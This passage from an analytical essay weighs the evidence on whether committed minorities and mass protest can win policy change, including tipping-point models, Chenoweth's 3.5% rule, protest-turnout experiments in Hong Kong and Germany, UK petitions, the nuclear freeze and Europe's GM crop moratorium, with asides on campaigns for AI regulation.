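More recent models make a universal share look even less likely. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026), the committed minority can move around a network and meet new neighbours. Even a little movement sharply reduced the share needed. In many versions of the model, the minority always won in the end, so its size mainly affected how long that took. *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (Raineri, Ye and Zino, 2026) works out which particular people in a network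 would have to commit themselves, rather than looking for a fixed share. People in its model can also act against their own opinions, for example because of social pressure.

For a campaign, the difference in incentives is a more serious problem than any doubt about the exact figure. The experiment tested a convention, where people gain by doing what others do, so a player who sticks to the old name once most others have switched loses money in nearly every round. A law such as a pesticide ban is a collective good, so people can free ride on a successful campaign for it and lose nothing by staying out.

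Some campaign aims resemble conventions. Engineers may be willing to publish safety tests if most of their colleagues do, or researchers may describe the risks of their work because journals and co-authors expect it. In such cases, the experiment is good evidence that a committed minority can have almost no lasting effect at one size and win over the majority at a slightly larger one, though the minority would still have to find out what that larger size is.

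### 3.5% and the fall of governments

The 3.5% figure comes from a dataset that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan published in 2011. According to Commons Library, an online resource for campaigners, the original version covered violent and nonviolent campaigns with "maximalist" goals, such as overthrowing a government or achieving territorial independence. A campaign counted as a success if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. The researchers measured participation as the number of people at the largest single event, usually a mass demonstration, or as the greatest number of fighters in an armed campaign. In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth reported that no campaign in the data had failed after 3.5% of the population took part in such an event.

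*Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020) criticises the climate movement Extinction Rebellion for claiming that it would certainly succeed once it mobilised 3.5% of the population in sustained protest. Extinction Rebellion campaigns in liberal democracies, whereas the campaigns in the data behind that figure opposed autocratic governments and occupying armies.

Large numbers may also help campaigns for technology regulation differently from campaigns against dictators. According to Commons Library, a turnout of 3.5% can disrupt the economy, reveal wider sympathy for the movement and persuade members of the elite to change sides. Nonviolent campaigns can also win over soldiers and police, some of whom have relatives in the crowd. A dictator whose soldiers refuse orders may fall within days. A parliament deciding whether to license a technology does not depend on soldiers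 in this way, and its members can wait for the protests to end.

The dataset leaves out campaigns for reform, such as those on civil rights, women's suffrage and animal cruelty. PBS (2023) notes that these were excluded because their success is harder to define, and that applying the rule to environmental movements would therefore be premature. Success is also hard to define for a campaign to regulate a technology, which might win a law that officials barely enforce, or a two-year pause when it sought ten years.

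Even for revolutions, the 3.5% figure only describes what happened in one set of cases. If no campaign in that set failed with more than 3.5% participation, a single failure of a larger campaign is enough to raise the figure. Chenoweth's *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (April 2020) reports such a failure in Bahrain, where the movement of 2011 to 2014 failed decisively although more than 6% of the population had taken part at its peak. Chenoweth therefore calls the rule a tendency rather than a law.

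The Center for American Progress lists a second exception, Brunei in 1962. The New European adds Hong Kong, where two million of about seven million people joined the pro-democracy protests. Alexei Anisin has also argued that the dataset omits some failed nonviolent uprisings, according to the *3.5% rule* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Even if every campaign that passed 3.5% of the population had won, this would be limited evidence that this share is enough, because few campaigns grow so large. Suppose 20 campaigns had passed 3.5% and all had won. If each had a 10% chance of failing, there would still have been about a 12% chance that all 20 succeeded.

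The data also do not show that turnout caused the successes. People may join a movement because the government already looks weak, in which case a huge crowd is partly a result of approaching victory. Chenoweth thinks momentum, organisation, strategic leadership and the ability to keep going are probably as important as numbers, and that movements often need them before they can attract 3.5% of the population. The campaigns in the data also took place before anybody was aiming for this figure. A movement that uses social media to fill the streets for one day might reach it without building any of the organisation that earlier movements needed. The effect of large crowds may also be changing. Dahl et al. (2026), in *Only a moment in time*, found that mass mobilisation has been more effective at bringing about transitions to democracy in some periods than in others.

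The figure could also discourage campaigners without good reason. In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. The planned march against superintelligence would bring out about 0.03% if it met its target of 100,000. But Chenoweth found that most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5%, so falling far short of it does not mean a campaign will fail.

Chenoweth's research supports the more modest conclusion that movements with large peak events have succeeded more often. The Harvard Kennedy School suggests one possible reason, which is that when so many people are active, many more probably sympathise with them. For a campaign that needs parliamentary votes, that wider sympathy may matter more than the crowd itself. Chenoweth warns that mobilising 3.5% of the population without building broader public support does not guarantee success.

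## What people do when they see others taking part

According to premise 4, people who see the early contributions join because of them. This can happen only among people who know about the campaign, and whether they join depends partly on what they learn from seeing others contribute.

### What a crowd reveals

Suppose 300 people protest outside a parliament against a new pesticide, and a farmer sees them on the evening news. She learns how many came, and she may also learn who they are. If they are growers from her own district, she has more reason to think that people like her object to the pesticide than if they are full-time activists. Because the protest was on the news, she also knows that her neighbours have probably seen it, and that they can assume she has.

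The last of these is important when people want to act only if others do too. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe has argued that public ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts help people coordinate because they create common knowledge.

Ten engineers at a company might each be willing to sign a letter about a safety problem, but only if the other nine sign. A colleague surveys them in confidence and emails each one privately that all ten are willing. Each engineer now knows that the others are willing, but she doesn't know that they got the same email, so she can't be sure they expect her to sign. If the colleague reads out the result at a meeting instead, that doubt disappears, even though the engineers learn no more about how many are willing than they would from the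 email.

The number of people who speak up can also change what others dare to say. People hide their preferences in democracies as well as under the authoritarian governments that Kuran wrote about. At a pesticide factory, 60 of 100 employees might privately favour stricter rules while only five say so, because the others think their colleagues would resent it. If 20 of the 60 speak in favour at a public hearing, the rest learn that their view is more common than they thought, and expressing it becomes less risky. If only two speak, the rest may conclude that they were right to keep quiet.

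### Two experiments in which bigger crowds put people off

In a survey by Robbins and colleagues, students were more willing to join an imaginary protest if it was larger. Cantoni and colleagues tested whether this holds for a real protest, the march that Hong Kong's democrats held every year on the 1 July anniversary of the territory's return to China.

A week before a march in 2016, researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go, and what share of the other students in the study they thought planned to. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true share, which was 17%. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone. 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

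The 17% figure was higher than some students had guessed and lower than others had, so it raised the first group's expectations and lowered the second group's. The table shows what happened to each group.

| | Students who had guessed too low | Students who had guessed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the figure on the turnout they expected | Up 4.5 points | Down 9.5 points |
| Marched without learning the figure | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |
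| Marched after learning the figure | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

In both groups, students were less likely to march if they expected more of the others to go. On average, an extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's own chance of marching by about 0.55 percentage points. The students' decisions were strategic substitutes, as described in the earlier sections.

Only 37 students marched, so these estimates depend on very few people. The larger effect comes from comparing 18 marchers with one, and the smaller is only marginally significant by itself. The finding is more credible because two separate groups showed effects in the same direction, and because the most obvious bias would have produced the opposite result. A student who wanted to please the researchers would presumably have been keener to march after hearing that many others planned to.

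The researchers had to rely on students' own reports of whether they had marched. To test whether students would answer sensitive questions honestly, the researchers asked one group some questions directly and let another group answer in a way that concealed each person's view. Students were about as willing to admit supporting independence for Hong Kong, a more extreme position than joining a legal march, when asked directly as when their views were concealed. But they under-reported support for political violence when asked directly.

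The 17% figure was also a poor forecast, because only 3% of the students went. Those who had guessed low were closer to the truth before the researchers corrected them. Campaigners who publish pledges run a similar risk, since people may stay at home because they expect a crowd that doesn't come.

If the researchers had told every student the figure and the effects had been the same, about 18 students who had guessed low would have dropped out of the march and about 23 who had guessed high would have joined it, a net gain of around five marchers. An announcement can therefore have an average effect close to zero even when it changes many people's decisions.

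Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons why the students behaved like this. The first is free riding. A student who expects a large turnout can leave the march to others if it needs only a certain number of people to show that the movement is strong. Students who scored higher on altruism and reciprocity were more likely to march, which fits the idea that they saw marching as a contribution to a collective good. The second is risk, because students thought the government was more likely to crack down on a larger protest. The third is that going to a small march is better proof of commitment. Among the marchers, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they expected had friends with stronger anti-authoritarian views.

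This evidence about motives is only suggestive. Fear of a crackdown would matter little in a legal campaign for technology regulation in a democracy, but the other two motives could matter just as much there.

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, ran a similar experiment in a democracy. They studied 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne around the global climate strike of September 2019. School pupils had led the earlier strikes, and this was the first to which the organisers explicitly invited adults. About 35% of the subjects said they planned to go or probably would, and the researchers told a random two-thirds of all the subjects the share for their own city. Of the subjects, 11% went to the rally in their city.

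Again, people who expected a larger turnout became less likely to go. Each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered the average person's chance of taking part by about 0.67 points. Among people who had guessed low, the information raised expected turnout by 4.2 points, which would cut their chance of going by nearly three points.

Without random assignment, the researchers would have reached the opposite conclusion. In the raw data, people who expected a larger turnout were slightly more likely to attend, perhaps because keen protesters tend to assume others are keen too. So if an organiser surveys a crowd and finds that most people expected a big turnout, the organiser can't infer that they came for that reason.

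### How much of a push survives

These estimates can be turned into a rough test of premise 4. Let b be the change in a person's chance of joining, in percentage points, when she expects turnout to be one point higher. Suppose that some outside effort, such as free coaches, would by itself raise turnout by m points. Once everybody expects the higher turnout and responds to it, the final increase is

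m/(1 − b)

With the German estimate of b, −0.67, a push that would otherwise raise turnout by ten points raises it by only six. With the Hong Kong estimate, −0.55, it raises turnout by about six and a half. The calculation assumes that people predict turnout correctly and respond in the same way at every level of turnout, which is unlikely to be exactly true. But the result is consistent with Jarke-Neuert and colleagues' conclusion that free riding offsets part of any increase in people's motivation to protest. Growth would continue without outside effort only if b were above one.

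However, the experiments tested only part of what people can learn from a crowd. The researchers gave each person a number privately, in an online survey. They didn't say who the other participants were, and nobody learned that the others had received the same number. In the example of the ten engineers, this is like the private email rather than the announcement at the meeting. Announcing the number publicly might have had a different effect.

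They also measured turnout at a single event. Someone who skips a march because enough people are going may be more willing to join the next one if the movement looks strong. Cantoni and colleagues point out that a large march can affect later turnout in this way, but their experiment could not measure that effect.

### When bigger crowds attract people

Another field experiment in Germany found opposite effects among the supporters of two rival movements. The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 potential protesters before two rallies by the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, and the left-wing counterprotests. Each person saw either a low or a high expert forecast of turnout for each side. In Berlin, the forecasts were 5,000 and 10,000.

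The high forecast for their own side lowered the share of AfD supporters who intended to take part by 6.1 percentage points, but the high forecast for the counterprotest raised the share among its supporters by 5.8 points. The forecast for the other side made no significant difference to either group. If the same holds in campaigns over technology regulation, a large rally by opponents probably won't keep supporters of regulation at home.

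These results mostly concern intentions. The researchers also asked people to send photographs of themselves at the protest, but few in Berlin and nobody in Erfurt sent any. The photographs from Berlin suggest the same pattern, though the effect is statistically significant only for the left.

Social rewards may explain the difference. The left-wing supporters knew more people who had protested before and were more likely to think of protests as fun. In Berlin, nightclubs organised a procession with electronic music against the AfD, whose rally consisted of speeches. Wider approval may have mattered too. In the researchers' survey of the general population, 43% said they would praise the Berlin counterprotesters and 24% said they would scorn them, compared with 20% and 54% for the AfD's protesters. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the two movements differ in many other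 ways, so this explanation is tentative.

The best evidence that participation spreads among people who know one another comes from Chile. In 2011, hundreds of thousands of high school students skipped school on days of national protest to demand changes to the education system. González (2020), in *Collective action in networks*, used attendance records for about 500,000 students to see whether absence on 16 June, the day of the first massive protest, spread among classmates. He counted as classmates everyone who had shared a class with a student since 2007, an average of 80 people.

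Classmates may all skip school for a shared reason, such as a popular teacher who supports the protest. To get around this, González looked at students whose classmates had former classmates at other schools. Some of those former classmates had skipped school in May for an earlier protest organised by university students. He assumed that their absence in May could affect a student in June only by making her own classmates more likely to skip.

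He estimated that a student was about 20 percentage points more likely to skip school when their whole network was absent than when it was all present. Absences among a student's classmates made no clear difference until about half of those classmates were missing, and extra absences had the most influence when 60% to 70% were missing. This resembles Granovetter's thresholds, although the relevant crowd is a student's own acquaintances rather than the whole country.

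Even so, the effect is too small to keep a movement growing by itself. In González's simplest estimate, b is about 0.09, so a push that directly raised absence by ten points would raise it by about 11 in total. If the whole 20-point effect comes after half the network is absent, b averages about 0.4 over that range, still well below one.

Absence from school is also an imperfect measure of protest. González compared the number of extra absences in Santiago with photographs of the rally there, in which students were recognisable by their uniforms, and estimated that 22% of those who skipped school attended the rally. The others may have protested elsewhere or stayed at home. When a classroom is empty, the teacher may also postpone the lesson, so a student misses less by being absent. Some of the effect may therefore have little to do with the protesters' cause.

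González found that classmates' influence was stronger in smaller networks but no stronger where mobile internet was available. He concludes that social pressures such as conformity probably mattered more than the flow of information.

Online networks may work differently. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied the role of VK, Russia's dominant social network, in the country's 2011 wave of protests. VK had spread early in the home cities of people who happened to study alongside its founder, which gave the researchers variation in VK use that had little to do with local politics. They estimated that 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. They have since published an online corrigendum, so these original figures call for some caution.

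Enikolopov and colleagues think VK made protests easier to coordinate. It does not seem to have worked by turning people against the government, because support for the government rose where more people used it. The researchers also found fewer protests in cities where users were more evenly divided between VK and Facebook. This fits Chwe's account of common knowledge, since people who use the same network can see that others have read the same announcement. Another possible explanation is that organisers found it harder to reach everybody through two networks.

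The Chilean and Russian studies are not direct evidence against the experiments because, as Cantoni and colleagues point out, such studies combine several effects. Someone whose friends protest, or who joins a social network, may learn when and where to meet and how bad the problem is, as well as how many people will come. Together, this information may make her more likely to go, even if the expected size of the crowd puts her off slightly.

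### Petitions with a public count

An online petition shows every visitor how many people have signed, and often how many more it needs. The UK government opened its first petition website in November 2006. A few months later, a petition against road pricing collected 1.8 million signatures, and many people credited it with reversing the policy.

In *Petition Growth and Success Rates*, Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013) followed more than 8,000 petitions on the UK No. 10 Downing Street website for two years. *Tweeting for the Cause* (2021) recounts that only 6% reached the 500 signatures then needed for an official response. Of those that did, 43% got there on the day they went online.

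The government later replaced the site and raised the targets to 10,000 signatures for a response and 100,000 for consideration for a debate in Parliament. The pattern of growth hardly changed. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013), in *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing*, recorded hourly signature counts for 19,789 petitions and found that only 5% reached 500. Petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours, when a steady pace would have given them fewer than 500.

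Most petitions still failed in the Parliament of 2015 to 2017. According to *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019), the government's petition site accepted 10,950 petitions, of which 486 reached 10,000 signatures and 65 reached 100,000. Almost two-thirds got fewer than 100 signatures, while the ten most popular received 30% of all signatures.

Hale and colleagues found that the number of signatures on the first day helps to predict a petition's final total, but this does not show that early signatures cause later ones. A petition on a subject that many people care about would start faster and finish higher even if nobody could see the count, and so would one whose author has a long mailing list or the support of a newspaper. A campaigner who bought 3,000 signatures on the first morning would probably not get the same result as one whose petition attracted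 them.

*Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (2014) tested the effect of visible popularity more directly, by examining what happened when the homepage of the government's website began to list the petitions that were gaining signatures fastest. The total number of signatures per day did not rise significantly, but a larger share went to the most popular petitions. Visitors can sign as many petitions as they like, but the petitions still compete for their attention.

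Official targets seem to affect signing too. Petitions rarely grew much after reaching 100,000 signatures. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* offers two possible explanations: the petition's creator campaigns less after it passes a target, or people think it has already succeeded and don't bother to sign. The second would be the same kind of free riding that stopped the school fund at $10,000, although signing takes a minute rather than a large sum of money.

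### When to show the numbers

An announcement about turnout affects people by correcting what they believed before. If most people underestimate support, the true figure should encourage those who are afraid of being alone, as in the pesticide factory, but discourage those who would happily leave the work to others, as it did the Hong Kong students who had guessed low. An organiser therefore needs to know what her supporters expect, and whether they are holding back from fear or because they think others will do enough.

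Whether a large expected turnout attracts people or puts them off may depend on the kind of campaign. Cantoni and colleagues expect it to put people off mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate protest, and to attract them in one-off uprisings that will either topple a regime or be crushed. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which people free ride when a movement has a modest goal and wait for one another when it aims to overturn the political order. Most campaigns for technology regulation are legal, last for years and have the relatively modest goal of passing a law. On both accounts, some of their supporters are likely to stay at home when they hear that a march will be large.

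Where the production function accelerates, a campaign can show people that their contributions now count for more by publishing its total alongside its target. A reader who sees "8,000 of the 10,000 signatures we need" has reason to think that the target is within reach and that her signature would help. If she sees only "8,000 people have already signed", she may think the campaign can manage without her. A target can also make the total look hopelessly small, as with the pledges for the march in Washington.

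As a campaign grows, each newcomer can first weaken and later strengthen other people's social reasons to join. In a theory that Cantoni and colleagues borrow from the economists Bénabou and Tirole, people take part in something admirable partly to show what kind of person they are. While few take part, each newcomer makes joining less distinctive, so people who want to stand out lose interest. Once most people take part, staying away begins to look bad, and each newcomer adds to the pressure to join. The Chilean students fit this later stage, since they responded to their classmates only after about half were absent.

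It would then matter how a campaign's supporters are distributed. Suppose 400 students support a strike, and each belongs to a single circle of 80 acquaintances. If they are spread evenly over 100 circles, each circle has four supporters, or 5%, and if the Chilean pattern holds, they will influence nobody. If they are concentrated in eight circles, each has 50, or about 63%, which is where González found the strongest influence. The national total is 400 in both cases, so a student who sees only that number can't tell whether most of her acquaintances support the strike or hardly any do.

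## A surge of protest and a movement that lasts

A campaign that has drawn a large crowd once still has to bring people back. In *Protests*, Cantoni, Kao and colleagues examined 1.2 million protest events in 218 countries between 1980 and 2020 and found that protest movements spread from place to place, spike, and then fall off. Crowds can shrink after a victory or a defeat, so the size of the biggest march is weak evidence for or against premise 5, that enough people stay once the first push ends.

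### Retention and recruitment

To see whether a campaign is self-sustaining, an organiser can measure how many participants return for the next event, how many new people each of them brings, and how much participation survives when outside money or news coverage falls. Let s be the share who return and b the number of new people each participant recruits. If N people attend one event and nothing else draws a crowd, the next event has

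(s + b)N

participants. Numbers grow only if s + b is more than one. A campaign that keeps 40% of its people from one event to the next needs each participant to bring in more than 0.6 new ones.

Turnout can also rise when s + b is below one, as long as something outside the campaign keeps bringing in people. In the table, a donor pays for adverts that bring 400 newcomers to each of campaign A's events after the first, while campaign B has no adverts.

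| Event | A: s + b = 0.9, plus 400 from adverts | B: s + b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| Third | 1,570 | 1,210 |
| Fourth | 1,813 | 1,331 |
| Fifth | 2,032 | 1,464 |

Campaign A could never grow beyond 4,000 people, because at that size the adverts only just replace those who leave. It would still stay ahead until the fourteenth event, so anyone who saw only these turnouts would think it was the stronger campaign. If the donor stopped paying after the fifth event, turnout would fall below 1,000 by the twelfth. Steady news coverage or an alarming government can also keep bringing in new people, as the donor's adverts do.

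If participants pay for the adverts, the newcomers count towards b, because they would keep coming for as long as participants kept giving. They would not count if the money depended on the original backers staying.

Besides asking newcomers what made them join, organisers can ask everyone at an event whether they came to the last one. The answers will be rough, since people forget, and some who miss one event return for a later one. A better test is to stop the adverts in a few randomly chosen towns and compare turnout there with turnout elsewhere. Few campaigns would willingly do this, so most learn whether their movement can sustain itself only when their funding or news coverage runs out.

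### Students paid to march once

People who march two years in a row may simply like marching. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) tested whether attending one march leads people to attend the next. They offered randomly chosen students at a Hong Kong university HK$350 to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 1 July march in 2017. The task took five minutes but required students to be at the march. Some other students got a similar offer to measure crowding in metro stations a week later. They marched no more often than students who got no offer, so the money itself does not seem to have affected their politics.

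The offer of payment raised turnout in 2017 by about ten percentage points, from about 1%. In 2018, when nobody was paid, the students who had received the offer were still about five points more likely to march. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that attending in 2017 because of the offer made a student about 47 percentage points more likely to attend a year later.

This lasting effect depended on other people. The researchers sorted the students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of study, and varied how many in each group got the offer. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the offer changed a student's chance of marching.

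| Who in the group got the offer | 2017 march | 2018 march |
|---|---|---|
| Only that student | +13.3 | −3.3 |
| About half | +10.5 | +2.9 |
| About three-quarters | +10.5 | +8.4 |

In 2017, the offer worked about equally well no matter who else received it. A year later, it had a clear positive effect only on students whose classmates had also received it. The small negative effect on students who got the offer alone may be due to chance.

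These students were more likely to report new or stronger friendships with politically active people if many of their classmates had also got the offer. Students with many such classmates were also the most likely to follow through on a plan to march, perhaps because friends told them where to meet or expected them to come. Bursztyn and colleagues found no convincing evidence that changed political views explained this result. The result is compatible with the earlier finding that Hong Kong students were less likely to march if they expected a large turnout, because a friend can make a march more enjoyable, while a crowd of strangers makes one more person seem less necessary.

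Friendship may not be the whole explanation. The offer had a larger effect on marching in groups where three-quarters of students got it than in groups where half did, but its effect on friendships was, if anything, larger in the latter. Also, fewer than 50 of the 849 students marched in 2017 and fewer than 40 in 2018, so a typical group had at most one marcher. Many of those who came back probably had no paid classmate marching with them the first time. They may have become friends with classmates by talking about the offer or the march.

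The payment raised retention (s) but not recruitment (b). Classmates who had not received the offer were no more likely to march in 2018, even in groups where most people had received it. Without recruits, even good retention only slows the decline. If an outside push brings in 100 people and 47% of the effect survives each year, about 22 remain after two years and about five after four.

Ordinary retention was a little lower. In surveys the researchers had run since 2014, between 24% and 43% of students who marched one year marched again the next. At those rates, each marcher would have to bring in, on average, 0.57 to 0.76 others a year to keep the number of student marchers constant.

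### How the nuclear freeze spread

The nuclear freeze campaign, which some opponents of AI development now take as a model, grew much faster than this. In December 1979, the defence and disarmament researcher Randall Forsberg urged a meeting of American peace activists to stop asking the United States to halt its nuclear build-up alone. She thought most Americans would support a halt that also bound the Soviet Union. Her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

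Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups first, then other large organisations and the general public, and enter electoral politics last. But activists in western Massachusetts had already begun collecting signatures in January 1980 to put the idea on a local ballot. They were led by Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft. An organiser interviewed in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* recalls that they first called it a moratorium and switched to "freeze" because it was a better term.

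That November, 59% voted in favour (Lovely, *Freeze AI!*, 2026). The measure passed in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, including 30 of the 33 that Ronald Reagan won in the same day's presidential election.

Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, describes how a California couple, Jo and Nick Seidita, read about the Massachusetts vote in a magazine and began organising among Unitarian Universalists, members of a liberal church. By August 1981, 84 groups had joined them. They collected more than 750,000 signatures to put the freeze on the state ballot, and it passed by 52% to 48%.

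By mid-1982, similar efforts had taken hold in three-quarters of the country's congressional districts. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in the country's history up to then. That autumn, the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, about a third of the American electorate had the chance to vote, making this the largest single-issue referendum the country had held.

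The campaign had far fewer regular volunteers than its crowds suggested. Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, estimates that it had 1,800 local chapters with 45,000 to 72,000 volunteers. Even if all of them had gone to New York, they would have been less than a tenth of the marchers.

### Simplicity, churches and an alarming government

Forsberg believed that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because these involved technical arguments and usually asked only one side to give something up. A voter could support a freeze without knowing how one missile differed from another. In terms of premise 1, the proposal helped people who feared nuclear war see what they had an interest in. It also gave local activists something to do, since any town meeting could vote on it.

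Such a simple demand was also easy to endorse without acting on it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but it was not binding and left the two governments to decide when and how to begin. The following week, Maar notes, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads.

Churches gave local freeze groups the social ties that new campaigns usually lack. Churchgoers already met every week, knew one another and trusted their clergy. Wittner reports that all the major religious bodies except the fundamentalist denominations supported the freeze, and the Catholic bishops condemned the arms race in a pastoral letter. In April 1982, a White House memo predicted that activist clergy and churchgoers would give the campaign a moral weight "critical to the success of the grassroots effort". If friendships keep people in a movement, as the Hong Kong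 experiment suggests, recruiting whole congregations should work better than recruiting the same number of strangers.

The Reagan administration's own policies and statements helped its opponents most. It began a large military build-up, and some officials talked as if the country could fight a nuclear war and recover. One said that everybody would survive if there were "enough shovels to go around". By early 1982, a third of Americans in a *Newsweek* poll thought the administration's policies were making nuclear war more likely. In the same poll, 60% supported a freeze, although 43% had not heard of the campaign for one.

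So some of the growth came from outside, as with campaign A's adverts. Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, argues that this is normal for movements against nuclear weapons. Some activists always work on the issue, but large numbers join them only when policy becomes alarming and experts who have lost the argument inside government appeal to the public. On his account, changes in politics explain more of the movements' rise and fall than changes in activists' tactics.

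But Reagan can't explain everything. The Massachusetts campaign began a year before he took office, and the Californians copied it because of its result rather than anything he had said. Nobody measured how many freeze supporters came through other supporters and how many through the news, so we can't tell whether s + b was ever above one.

### When the money and the news coverage stopped

Media coverage of the nuclear freeze campaign fell quickly after 1983. That March, Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile shield, which let him present himself as the one with a plan to end the nuclear threat. In September, the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and trust in any agreement with Moscow fell. After Reagan won re-election in 1984, foundations and large donors withdrew most of their support.

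Meyer thinks such movements shrink when governments seem to be dealing with the problem, because protest then feels less urgent. A change in the governments' tone can be enough, even if they have removed few weapons. He doubts that people simply got tired. If he is right, a campaign can lose participants because it has partly succeeded.

The freeze organisation merged with an older group, SANE, in 1987, but many of its local chapters continued after the organisation's income ran out. Kleidman, who had been active in the freeze campaign, compares it with two earlier American peace campaigns. The budgets below are in 1984 dollars.

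| | Emergency Peace Campaign, 1936–37 | SANE's test ban campaign, 1957–63 | Nuclear freeze, 1979–86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest annual budget | Almost $2 million | $760,000 | $1.3 million |
| Paid staff of the central organisation | 200 | 12 | 25 |
| Local chapters | Almost 1,700, mostly of one or two people | 175 | 1,800 |
| Afterwards | All chapters closed with the national office | A few staff and a handful of volunteer chapters kept it going | Many chapters survived and some grew |

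The 1930s campaign had nearly as many chapters as the freeze, but its staff planned the programme and the local contacts mainly helped to carry it out. The contacts dealt with the office and seldom with one another, so nothing held them together when it closed. Freeze volunteers ran their own chapters, chose their own tactics and knew the people they worked with. This difference is consistent with the idea that retention depends on personal ties, but three campaigns are far too few to establish it, and the organisers of the 1930s campaign had never meant it to last more than two years.

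Money could even make it harder to build such ties. The Californian campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, much of it directed by Harold Willens, a wealthy businessman. It won the vote, but one activist complained that it had not built networks that could produce a hundred letters at short notice.

The groups that survived were often small and got smaller. Colwell and Bond (1994), in *American Peace Movement Organizations*, surveyed peace groups of all kinds in 1988 and, in 1992, again contacted those that had replied. Among the smaller groups, median membership fell from 63 to 45 and median annual spending fell from $6,250 to $2,800. The larger groups also lost members, but their median spending rose from $85,000 to $110,700. The true decline was probably steeper, because groups that had dissolved could not answer the second survey. By then, the end of the Cold War had removed much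 of the reason to join.

The freeze therefore only partly supports premise 5. Enough people stayed to sustain an organisation, which, as Peace Action, was still the largest grassroots peace group in the United States when Wittner wrote about it in 2010. But it never again brought out anything like a million people.

### Did the freeze change policy?

Wittner argues that the movement against nuclear weapons influenced policy. In April 1982, shortly after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, met leaders of the Western peace movement and credited such movements with influencing his thinking. The two governments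 then agreed to large cuts in nuclear weapons.

Other historians credit Reagan himself, whom they portray as having sincerely opposed nuclear weapons long before the freeze. Maar replies that this neglects domestic politics, and uses White House documents to show how worried Reagan's staff were. The national security adviser wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Officials set up a group to oppose the freeze and worked against it in every state that voted on it.

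These documents are strong evidence that the White House feared the campaign, but a government can fear a movement and respond only with better public relations. One aide suggested adopting the word "freeze" for that purpose. The change in Reagan's language is easier to attribute to the campaign, because it came soon after the resolution and served an obvious political need. The treaties came years later, when the crowds had gone and the Soviet Union had a new leader, so the case that the campaign influenced them is weaker.

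Meyer points out that officials rarely admit giving in to protesters, so researchers must look for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests. He credits the freeze movement with helping to restore arms control talks, which later gave Gorbachev room for reform. He also warns that arms control can protect an arms race. After the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, testing continued underground and the number of tests increased.

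### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops kept much of what they won without having to keep holding mass protests. Their campaign also began after outside events alarmed the public. In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". That autumn, the first large shipments of American GM soya reached European ports, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it.

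Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups campaigned for bans, and some activists uprooted trial crops. Campaigners also put pressure on supermarkets. A few chains sold most of the food in countries such as Britain, and each had a valuable reputation and close rivals. Suppose a chain has ten million customers, makes £20 a year from each, and would save £3 million a year by using GM ingredients. It would lose money by using them if more than 150,000 customers, or 1.5%, went elsewhere. Campaigners therefore needed only a small share of shoppers to be willing to change shops.

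Free riding is also less of a problem here than with a march, because a shopper who avoids GM food gets what she wants whether or not anyone else avoids it.

Once one chain promised to drop GM ingredients, its rivals had more to lose by keeping them. In Britain, the frozen food chain Iceland was the first to do so, in 1998, and by the end of 1999 nearly all the large supermarkets had promised to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products. In March 1999, Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer joined Carrefour of France and several other European chains to find suppliers of non-GM ingredients, which spread the start-up cost. After that, the chains had contracts and tests in place, and returning to GM ingredients would have required a new decision that none of them wanted to announce.

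The European Union (EU) also approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. No law suspended approvals, so people call this period the de facto moratorium. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. Approval by the member governments required 62 of their 87 votes, so these five, which held 30, could prevent it. The European Commission could approve a crop when governments were deadlocked, but it chose not to.

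Here the legal default favoured the campaigners. A company could not sell a new GM crop until the EU approved it, so opponents got what they wanted as long as the EU made no decision. The default worked against the freeze campaign, because weapons production continued unless Congress, the president and the Soviet government all agreed to stop.

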